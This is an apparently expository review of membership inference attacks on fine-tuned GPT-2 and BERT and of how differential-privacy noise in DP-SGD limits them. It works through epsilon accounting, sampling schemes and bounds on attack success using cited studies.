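# Differential privacy noise and membership inference against fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT

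## Fine-tuning, membership inference and differential privacy

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given text was in a model's training data. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. When the computation is model training, this also limits what a membership inference attack can reveal. Researchers often test these attacks against differentially private training on GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018), language models with public weights that are small enough to train repeatedly with different amounts of noise.

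### The models, and where private text comes in

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The smallest version OpenAI described has 117 million parameters and the largest has 1.5 billion.

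Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, masking most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The two main versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters. People mostly use BERT to classify and label text, which they do by adding a small output layer and continuing to train on labelled examples.

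This further training on a narrower set of texts is called fine-tuning, and private text usually enters at this stage. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on fine-tuned models and defences against them, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) point out that developers pre-train mostly on public datasets, while fine-tuning sets tend to be smaller and proprietary, such as a hospital's notes or a bank's loan files.

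Membership inference is also easier against fine-tuning data than against pre-training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on the pre-training data of models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, nearly every score was below 0.6, except on computer code. They attribute the low scores to very large datasets that the model goes through about once, and to text that members and non-members share, such as stock phrases and quotations.

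Fine-tuning sets are small, and training often goes over them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack on the largest GPT-2, fine-tuned on news articles without privacy protection, scored 0.895 after one pass over the articles and 0.957 after three. The experiment used the largest version because it memorises more, so smaller versions should leak less.

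### The membership game

Knowing that a text was in the training data can expose private information. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a patient whose record helped train a model about a disease. That fact alone can reveal that the patient has the disease.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes GPT-2 on notes from its HIV clinic and lets outside companies query the model. An insurer has a note about one of its customers that mentions tiredness, a change of tablets and a return visit in three months, but doesn't name the condition. If the insurer can tell that the note was in the fine-tuning data, it learns the diagnosis. The attacker already has the text and learns only that it was in the dataset, so the harm depends on what the dataset is.

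Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the attack into a game with exact rules. Applied to the clinic, it runs like this:

1. A challenger draws a set of notes from some population of notes and fine-tunes the model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and hides the result.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a note at random from the fine-tuning set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh note from the same population (a non-member).
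4. The attacker receives the note and access to the model, and guesses heads or tails.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. The notes used in fine-tuning and the notes left out come from the same population, so an attacker can do better than chance only by using the model.

Experiments can draw members and non-members from different distributions without anyone noticing. Duan and colleagues found that some earlier attacks on pre-training data succeeded because members and non-members came from different periods, which an attacker can tell apart with little use of the model. Researchers usually avoid this by splitting one dataset into members and non-members. For example, in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned on 15,000 clinical notes and held back another 15,000 as non-members.

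The game also leaves out what a model lets others infer about people who aren't in its training data, which people often count as a privacy loss. A model trained on the clinic's notes may learn that a certain pattern of symptoms goes with HIV, and anyone could then apply that pattern to patients whose notes the hospital never used. Shokri and colleagues regard this as unavoidable in any model that generalises. The game measures the extra exposure of the people whose texts were in the data.

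### Scoring an attack

In most attacks, the attacker scores each text, typically by how well the model predicts it, and labels every text above some threshold a member. Here are invented scores for 100 member notes and 100 non-member notes, where 4 means "almost certainly in the data" and 1 means "probably new".

| Score | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 49 |
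| 1 | 50 | 50 |

If the attacker flags every note that scores 3 or more, they catch 5 of the 100 members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 5%, and wrongly flag 1 of the 100 non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 5%. Flagging notes at random would catch members and non-members at the same rate, so the TPR would be 1%.

Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here it is 0.04, and random guessing gives 0. Yeom and colleagues define it as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. The two definitions agree when members and non-members are equally likely. In this case the attacker is right on 5% of members and 99% of non-members, or 52% on average, and 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. Advantage depends on the threshold. If the attacker flags everything that scores 2 or more, it flags half of each group and the advantage is zero.

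AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counting half. The table's 100 members and 100 non-members form 10,000 pairs. The member scores higher in 2,749 pairs and ties in 4,706, so the AUC is (2,749 + 4,706 / 2) / 10,000, or about 0.51.

The attack worked for the four patients at the top of the table, who are all members and have no non-member near them. An auditor who saw only the 0.51 would probably call the attack a guess. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

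Average accuracy can also overstate how well an attack identifies members. Carlini and colleagues ran a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack labeled a picture a member if the model's error on it was low, and it was right 60% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught no members. It was reliable only for pictures with very high error, which were non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, along with the full ROC curve.

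Measuring low false positive rates takes a lot of data, though. In the table, a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a single false alarm. Even if the scores carried no information, the four top-scoring notes would all be members about one time in sixteen. Jawad and colleagues have 15,000 non-members, so a 1% rate corresponds to 150 false alarms, which is enough for a usable estimate. At 0.1% there are only 15, and they warn against reading much into small differences at that rate.

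### The (ε, δ) definition

An attack score describes one attack on one model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and it holds against every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Write M for the whole procedure, with all its random choices, and let D and D′ be any two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ by one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of models it could produce,

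Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that adding one example to the data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so removing an example is subject to the same limit. In the hospital's case, D might be the clinic's notes including the customer's note, and D′ the same notes without it. If the two training runs yield nearly the same distribution of possible models, the insurer can learn little from the model about which run took place.

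Epsilon is easy to misread because the privacy bound grows exponentially with it. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. A large epsilon therefore rules out very little by itself, and only experiments can show whether actual attacks can exploit such a loose bound.

The definition includes δ because the pure version, with δ = 0, is very strict. Any outcome that is impossible without the customer's note would have to be impossible with it. Jawad and colleagues describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is a useful reading, although formally δ is an allowance added to each inequality. It has to be tiny because a procedure that published each training text word for word with probability δ would satisfy the definition for any ε. With 15,000 notes, such a procedure would publish 0.15 notes on average at the common choice of δ =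 0.00001, and 15 at δ = 0.001.

"Differ by one example" also has two meanings. Some authors add or remove an example, while others, including Yeom and colleagues, replace one example with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition may have an ε as high as 2 under the replacement definition. The same ε in two papers may therefore not represent quite the same guarantee.

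Another mismatch is that the definition's inequality covers every example in every dataset, including the strangest note in the clinic's files, while the game uses a randomly chosen member. An attack score therefore mostly reflects ordinary notes.

### What the model is still good for

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise. The noise also impairs learning, so every privacy result needs an accompanying measure of model quality.

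GPT-2 is usually evaluated by perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 50 means that the geometric average of these probabilities was about 1 in 50. Lower is better, but scores are comparable only on the same text. For example, OpenAI reported 8.6 for GPT-2 on one standard test and 35.76 on another.

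Before fine-tuning on Jawad and colleagues' clinical notes, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 51.9 on the notes it would be trained on (the members) and 52.3 on the held-out notes. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 7.7 and 11.9. The drop from 52.3 to 11.9 on the held-out notes reflects real learning and is the figure to quote for quality. An attacker can exploit the gap between 7.7 and 11.9. Yeom and colleagues proved that such a gap is enough for an attack to work. They also deliberately designed a training algorithm that reveals members with hardly any gap, so a small gap does not prove that a model is safe.

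BERT does not produce next-token probabilities, so its counterpart to GPT-2's loss is the masked-language-model loss. Some tokens are hidden, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that BERT gives to each hidden token. If BERT gave every hidden token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69. This loss is not comparable with GPT-2's because BERT predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides of it.

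For a task such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of held-out examples the model gets right. The smaller BERT scored 93.5% on a standard test of this kind after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy should be compared with the score from guessing. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 got 24.3% right before fine-tuning and 29.2% after. Blind guessing gives 25%, so the noise could remove little accuracy, and a small loss on such a task is weak evidence that differential privacy does little harm to accuracy.

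Lowering epsilon requires more noise, which brings the attack closer to random guessing but makes the model less useful. At what epsilon does the attack do no better than guessing, and how useful is the model at that point?

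## How the noise multiplier determines epsilon

DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, and the noise multiplier σ sets how much. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the method its standard form. Abadi et al. also considered adding noise once, to the finished model, but nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can move a neural network's final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. It is much easier to limit one example's effect on each step and then add up the privacy loss across steps.

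### One training step

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's loss on an example rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples joins independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size. This is called Poisson sampling.
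2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the expected batch size: g̃ = (Σ ḡᵢ + noise) / L.
6. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

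With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 10 to length 1 without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C. Without clipping, a single unusual clinical note could produce a gradient hundreds of times longer than the rest, and no fixed amount of noise would reliably hide it. Ordinary training sometimes clips too, but usually after averaging, which doesn't limit any one example's contribution.

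One example can move the summed gradient by at most the clipping norm C, and the added noise has standard deviation σC. Privacy depends on these two quantities only through their ratio, 1/σ, so C drops out of the calculation. C still affects learning, because a lower C shrinks more gradients and a higher C adds more noise.

The optimizer receives only the noisy gradient, and further processing of a differentially private result does not weaken its privacy guarantee. DP-Adam therefore has the same epsilon as DP-SGD with the same σ, q, number of steps and δ.

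### What one step can reveal

The guarantee has to hold against an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and knows every training example except the target. In the worst case, the attacker also knows the target's clipped gradient. At each step, the attacker then needs only the component of the noisy sum along the target's gradient, in units of C, after subtracting the other examples' contributions. This number is 1 plus noise if the target was in the batch and 0 plus noise if not, where the noise has standard deviation σ.

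The privacy loss of an observation is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is with the target than without the target. If a target in the training data is certain to be in the batch, the loss for an observed value x is (2x − 1)/(2σ²). When the target is present, the loss averages 1/(2σ²) and has a standard deviation of 1/σ. At σ = 2 the average is 0.125, which is weak evidence. At σ = 0.5 the average is 2, and the loss is 6 or more about 2% of the time.

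Sampling weakens the evidence because the attacker doesn't know which batches included the target. If the target is picked for each batch with probability q, an observation that is R times as likely with the target in the batch as without it becomes only 1 − q + qR times as likely once the attacker allows for the chance that the target wasn't picked. When q is 4/15,000, or about 0.00027, a factor of 100 shrinks to 1.03, which is almost no evidence, but a factor of 100,000 still leaves a factor of 28.

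### Adding up the steps

A privacy accountant combines σ, q, the number of steps T and the chosen δ into one epsilon for the whole run. Adding up the per-step epsilons would also give a valid bound, but it would be far too pessimistic, because the privacy loss would reach that total only if the attacker got unusually strong evidence at every step.

Abadi and colleagues introduced a better method, the moments accountant. For a single step, it computes the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss), for many values of λ. These logarithms simply add across steps. The accountant then finds the λ that gives the best epsilon for the chosen δ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues got an epsilon of 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. They also proved that some constant c makes the following amount of noise sufficient:

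σ ≥ c × q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / ε.

Under this rule, epsilon doubles if the number of steps quadruples or the noise multiplier σ is halved. Making δ ten times smaller barely changes epsilon.

Most later work uses Rényi accountants, which track privacy loss the same way but with Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both methods lose some precision when they turn averages into a bound on rare events. Numerical accountants avoid most of this imprecision by computing the whole distribution of the privacy loss and combining it across steps.

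Different accounting methods can give very different epsilons for the same training. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5, with δ = 0.000001 and each example joining each batch with probability 1/10,000. Rényi accounting gave an upper limit on epsilon of 3.43, and numerical accounting gave 1.96. Both limits are valid.

### Why epsilon climbs steeply below σ = 1

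Halving σ doubles epsilon only when epsilon is below some constant times q²T. For GPT-2 fine-tuned with small batches, q²T can be around 0.001, so this rule does not apply. Epsilon then depends on σ mainly through e^(1/σ²).

It appears directly in a formula from Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*. They studied random allocation, in which each example joins exactly one randomly chosen step per epoch (a pass over the data). With M steps per epoch and E epochs, and with members and non-members equally likely, no attack on the final model can be right more often than

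1/2 + 1/4 × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ² and changes slowly with σ. It rises from 0.28 at σ = 2 to 1.7 at σ = 1, 54 at σ = 0.5, 517 at σ = 0.4, and about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at σ = 0.1.

Using smaller batches doesn't help much once σ is this low. Ertan and van Dijk also give a floor of 1/√(2 ln M), where M is the number of steps per epoch. For large M, if σ is below the floor, one epoch of worst-case training lets the best attacker guess right more than 70% of the time. The floor falls only from about 0.25 at 3,750 steps per epoch to 0.19 at a million. It comes from work on shuffled batches, but *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) reports that such limits also hold for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

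In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on hospital records with noise multipliers (σ) from 2 down to 0.0001, plus a run with practically no noise. Their Rényi accounting gave an epsilon below 1 only at σ = 1 or more. At σ = 0.1, a single appearance in a batch gives an average privacy loss of 50, so the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection, regardless of how well the attacks perform.

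### A GPT-2 run, worked through

Jawad and colleagues describe one set of GPT-2 runs in enough detail to follow the calculation. They trained on 15,000 clinical notes for three epochs with an expected batch size of 4, which gives 11,250 steps. They set C = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and they used Opacus, a PyTorch library for differentially private training. The last column below is a rough estimate, explained under the table.

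| σ | Target ε | Achieved ε | e^(achieved ε) | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.781 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.607 | 2 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.485 | 4 | 2.84 | 17 | 3.2 |
| 0.398 | 8 | 6.37 | 580 | 6.2 |

From the top row to the bottom, σ falls by half and the achieved epsilon rises 29-fold.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. Each note joins about three batches during the run. A δ of 0.00001 roughly allows one to ignore outcomes rarer than 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 300,000 for each of the three batches. For a Gaussian, that cutoff is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest privacy loss to consider is about 1/(2σ²) + 4.5/σ. At σ = 0.781 this loss is 6.6, a likelihood ratio of about 720. Sampling reduces the ratio to 1.19, and its logarithm gives an ε of about 0.18. At σ = 0.398 the loss is 14.5, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 million. Sampling reduces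 that ratio to about 510, which gives an ε of about 6.2.

The target is the epsilon that Jawad and colleagues aimed for when they chose σ. The achieved epsilon is the accountant's figure at the end of training, which they treat as the actual guarantee. They don't explain why the two differ so much, and the only accountant they name is the Rényi one in Opacus. But a rough Rényi calculation for these values of σ gives about 1, 2, 4 and 8, while the estimate above, which imitates a numerical accountant, is close to the achieved figures. They probably chose the noise with Rényi accounting and got the final figures from a tighter method.

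If a paper reports only target epsilons, its attacks may have been tested against much stronger privacy than the reported values suggest. In the first run, e^ε is 2.7 for the target but only 1.2 for the achieved guarantee. In the last run, it is nearly 3,000 for the target and 580 for the achieved guarantee. Results from different papers are also hard to compare unless their epsilons come from the same kind of accountant.

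### Noise a thousand times longer than the gradient

After division by the batch size, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σC/L. In the run with the least noise, this is 0.398 × 1 / 4, or about 0.1. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √124,000,000, or 1,100, while the average of four clipped gradients has a length of at most 1.

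In this run, GPT-2's perplexity on the held-out notes fell from 52.3 to 26.7 even though the noise was much longer than the gradient. The noise's length overstates its effect because the noise spreads evenly over 124 million directions, while the gradient points in one. Along the gradient's direction, the noise is only about 0.1, against a gradient of up to 1. The rest of the noise pushes the model in directions that are about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. For small steps, lowering the learning rate reduces the harm from this noise faster than it reduces the benefit of following the gradient, because the harm scales with the square of the learning rate and the benefit scales linearly.

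Noise also partly cancels from step to step. Over 11,250 steps, the noise along any one direction adds up to about 0.1 × √11,250, or 10.6. A pattern that many notes share and that contributes a steady 0.01 per step adds up to 112. A pattern found in only one note contributes in about three batches, by at most 1/4 each time, for a total of at most about 0.75. This suggests why a model can learn the general language of clinical notes while keeping very little of any one note. These sums assume plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate and ignore how each step changes later gradients.

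Epsilon has to cover an attacker who saw every training step, while the membership inference tests assume one who sees only the finished model. This is one reason epsilon can look alarmingly high for a model that leaks little in tests.

A larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples. Suppose the expected batch size rises from 4 to 64, still for three epochs. Each note now joins any given batch 16 times as often, so σ has to rise to keep epsilon at about 6, but only from 0.4 to roughly 0.5. The per-step noise on each parameter falls from 0.1 to about 0.008. Because the run has one-sixteenth as many steps over which noise can cancel, the signal improves only about threefold relative to the noise over the whole run. The gain disappears once σ is well above 1, because the σ needed for a fixed epsilon then grows with the square root of the batch size, which cancels the benefit.

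Memory doesn't have to limit the batch size, because the program can sum the clipped gradients a few examples at a time and add the noise once to the total. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016. Training fewer parameters, as LoRA does, also shortens the noise vector.

### Adding a note or replacing one

Jawad and colleagues used Opacus's accounting, in which neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one example. This fits membership inference, which tests whether a note was in the training data.

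Comparing datasets with and without one note fits less well when the attacker already knows that a patient's note was in the data and wants to learn what it contained. The comparison should then be between two datasets in which one note replaces another. A replacement can move the clipped sum by up to 2C, because the old and new notes' gradients can each have length C and point in opposite directions. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard conversion, which doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, where ε is the value before doubling.

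The conversion raises δ as well as epsilon. For the run with an epsilon of 6.37, it gives an epsilon of 12.74 and a δ of about 0.006, which would allow a procedure to publish 88 of the 15,000 notes on average. For the run with an epsilon of 0.22, it gives an epsilon of 0.44 and a δ of 0.00002, which is still a strong guarantee. An accountant that works with replacement from the start gives tighter figures than this conversion.

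Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether the difference appears in practice. They built pairs of canaries (artificial examples for measuring leakage) whose gradients pointed in opposite directions, then trained models with one or the other. The measured leakage exceeded what the add-or-remove epsilon allowed but stayed within the epsilon they had computed for replacement.

### Shuffled batches

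The accounting may also describe a different training procedure from the one that ran. The usual accountants assume Poisson sampling, but most training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues did this too, and said they assumed independent sampling for ease of analysis. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes leading implementations that still shuffle and report guarantees as though they had used Poisson sampling.

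Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed how much the choice between Poisson sampling and shuffling can change epsilon. In their example with σ = 0.5, epsilon is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling and above 10.99 under shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order, with no randomness in the batches, gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. At σ = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

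With equal-sized batches, the other examples can reveal which batch contains the target. If every other example contributes the largest gradient that clipping allows, all in one direction, and the target's gradient points the opposite way, then every batch without the target has the same sum, apart from noise. The batch with the target has a different sum, so an attacker can find it when the noise is low. Random batches improve privacy only by hiding which batch contains the target, so their benefit is lost here. Under Poisson sampling, each example joins a batch independently, so the other examples carry no information about where the target is.

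This is a worst case, and ordinary notes don't all push in the same direction. A guarantee has to cover it anyway.

In the follow-up *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the result to several epochs. They also trained models on 46 million advertising records. At the same σ, Poisson-sampled and shuffled batches produced models of similar quality. When they accounted for each kind separately, Poisson sampling gave better models at low epsilon, and shuffling was slightly better at high epsilon.

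Jawad and colleagues report using Poisson sampling, so their epsilons don't have this problem. If they had taken the notes in a fixed order with the same noise, epsilon would have been about 11 instead of 0.22 for the run with the most noise, and about 27 instead of 6.37 for the run with the least. The higher figures come from an exact formula for fixed-order batches. They are also upper limits for shuffling, which is never less private than a fixed order. We don't know how far below them the true values for shuffling are, because nobody has a tight upper limit for it.

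With Poisson sampling, about 5% of the examples never join any batch over three epochs. In Jawad and colleagues' runs, that is about 750 of the 15,000 notes. The model never trains on those notes, so an attack cannot detect them, but the experiment presumably counts them as members, which slightly lowers the attack scores.

Random allocation avoids this because every example joins one step per epoch, as it would with shuffling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives tight privacy bounds for it and a counterexample that explains why the same method fails for true shuffling. Ertan and van Dijk then computed the smallest σ that random allocation needs for a given limit on attack accuracy. In tests on image classifiers and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, this σ raised average model accuracy by 0.43 to 2.38 percentage points compared with the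 larger σ from their simpler formula.

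## What a given epsilon guarantees against any attack

The epsilon computed by the privacy accountant limits how well any membership inference attack can do. At the epsilons common in language-model work, the limit derived from epsilon alone is very loose, but the calculation that produces epsilon can also give much tighter limits.

### The limit on true and false positives

Suppose the coin in the clinic example determines whether the hospital trains on D, which contains one particular note, or on D′, the same notes without it. An attack takes the trained model and outputs "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models for which it outputs "member". The attack's TPR is the probability that training on D produces a model in S, and its FPR is the probability that training on D′ produces one.

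The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, so it covers S:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

It also covers the models outside S, with D and D′ swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

The first inequality limits attacks that rarely flag a non-member. Under the second, an attack that rarely misses a member must also flag many non-members.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a limit on advantage:

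TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound and compares it with two older ones. Yeom and colleagues had proved that advantage is at most e^ε − 1, and later work lowered the limit to 1 − e^−ε × (1 − δ). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the oldest bound is 1.72, which has no effect because advantage cannot exceed 1. The second is 0.63, and the newest is 0.46.

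In the balanced game, an attack's accuracy is (1 + advantage) / 2. When δ = 0, accuracy is therefore at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2, 95% at ε = 3 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

AUC has the same limit, e^ε / (1 + e^ε). On a plot of TPR against FPR, the two inequalities are straight lines, and no attack can be above either one. The lines cross where FPR is 1 / (1 + e^ε) and TPR is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so the area below both is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

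At an FPR of 1%, the first inequality limits the TPR to 2.7% at ε = 1, 7.4% at ε = 2 and 20% at ε = 3. The limit reaches 99% at about ε = 4.6. A δ of 0.00001 adds only 0.001 percentage points to each of these limits.

Epsilon alone cannot give a tighter limit on attacks. Suppose a procedure publishes whether the note was in the data, and its answer is correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and wrong otherwise. This procedure satisfies the definition with exactly that ε, and an attacker who accepts its answer reaches the limit.

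How sure an attacker can become also depends on how sure they were at the start. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a note is a member by at most e^ε. At ε = 3, an insurer who starts at even odds can become at most 95% sure, while one who starts at odds of about 1 in 1,000 can become at most about 2% sure.

Most experiments differ slightly from this coin flip because they fix the size of the training set, so another note takes a non-member's place. The relevant epsilon is then the one for replacing one note with another. Humphries and colleagues proved their bound for that case and showed that it also holds in Yeom and colleagues' game.

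### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

A single pair of ε and δ describes noisy training incompletely, because the same training run satisfies many pairs at once. A smaller ε is always available at the price of a larger δ. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed keeping the whole set of guarantees as one curve. For each false positive rate α, their trade-off function f(α) gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve. Pure guessing gives f(α) = 1 − α, and curves closer to that line mean more privacy. A single (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to the curve

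f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^−ε × (1 − δ − α)},

which is the two inequalities again, written for the false negative rate.

Gaussian noise has a smoother curve with a single parameter, μ. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and one with mean μ. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting one example's presence is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, which of the two distributions it came from. The curve is

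f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a procedure adds noise with standard deviation σC to a sum that one example can move by at most C, it has μ = 1/σ exactly. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%, which they call basically non-private.

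The AUC limit for this curve is Φ(μ/√2), the probability that a draw from the second distribution exceeds a draw from the first. The second draw minus the first is normal with mean μ and standard deviation √2.

Dong and colleagues also give the exact conversion between μ and the older parameters:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Solving it for μ at δ = 0.00001 gives the limits below for one release with Gaussian noise.

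| ε | μ | AUC limit, Gaussian noise | AUC limit, ε alone | TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian noise | TPR at 1% FPR, ε alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.575 | 0.73 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 5.4% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 25% | 99.97% |

The gap in the last row arises because the bound there uses only the guarantee at a tiny δ. The release with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 also satisfies ε = 3 at δ = 0.082. Putting that pair into the first inequality limits the TPR at 1% FPR to 28%, close to the exact 25%. A δ of 0.082 would be alarming for a procedure that might publish a note outright, but Gaussian noise does not fail that way. The two pairs are points on the same curve of δ against ε.

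There is less to gain when epsilon is small. At ε = 1, the limit on TPR at 1% FPR falls only from 2.7% to 2.0%, although the limit on AUC falls considerably.

### AUC ceilings for the GPT-2 runs

Training takes thousands of noisy steps on random batches, so its curve is not exactly Gaussian. Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for privacy: when many steps each reveal very little, their combined trade-off curve approaches a Gaussian one. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, applied the theorem to DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and got

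μ ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For one of their models, which classified handwritten digits, this approach showed that an attack's false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 77.6%, which limits its advantage to 0.22. A single epsilon of 3.01 from the moments accountant guaranteed a sum of only 9.4%, which allows an advantage of up to 0.91. Most of that gap comes from using a whole curve instead of a single epsilon, since their own approach gives this model an epsilon of 2.32, which alone would still allow an advantage of 0.82.

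In Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, q is 4/15,000 and T is 11,250, so q√T is 0.0283. With the least noise, σ = 0.398, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is about 551 and its square root is 23.5. This gives μ = 0.66 and an AUC ceiling of Φ(0.47), or 0.68. The table shows the same calculation for all four runs, along with a strict limit explained below.

| σ | Achieved ε | AUC limit, ε alone | μ | AUC ceiling, approximation | AUC ceiling, strict |
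|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.781 | 0.22 | 0.555 | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| 0.607 | 0.79 | 0.688 | 0.106 | 0.530 | 0.531 |
| 0.485 | 2.84 | 0.945 | 0.235 | 0.566 | 0.569 |
| 0.398 | 6.37 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.715 |

At ε = 2.84, epsilon alone would allow an almost perfect attack, while the approximation leaves an attacker at most 0.07 above guessing.

The approximation is rough at small σ. Bu and colleagues derived it for a growing number of steps with q√T held steady, and they recommend that σ not be too small. Jawad and colleagues' runs don't really fit either condition. Each note appears only about three times, with an average privacy loss of about 3.2 per appearance at σ = 0.398, so the total is made up of a few large contributions.

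The error shows up in epsilon. A μ of 0.664 would imply an epsilon of about 2.7, but the accountant gives 6.37. At σ = 0.781 the two epsilons are close, at 0.19 and 0.22.

Other work has found the same weakness. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) notes that the formula gives approximations, not strict upper bounds, and is likely to be inaccurate when there are few steps. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports that a Gaussian approximation understates the privacy loss at a sampling rate of 0.1.

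Epsilon at a tiny δ depends on very rare outcomes, where the approximation is worst. AUC is an average over all outcomes, and it has a strict limit that does not rely on the number of steps being large:

1. Let L be the factor by which the note's presence makes a given training outcome more or less likely.
2. Give each outcome a rank between 0 and 1: the share of runs without the note that the attack scores lower, with ties counting half. Over runs without the note, the rank averages 1/2 and its variance is at most 1/12.
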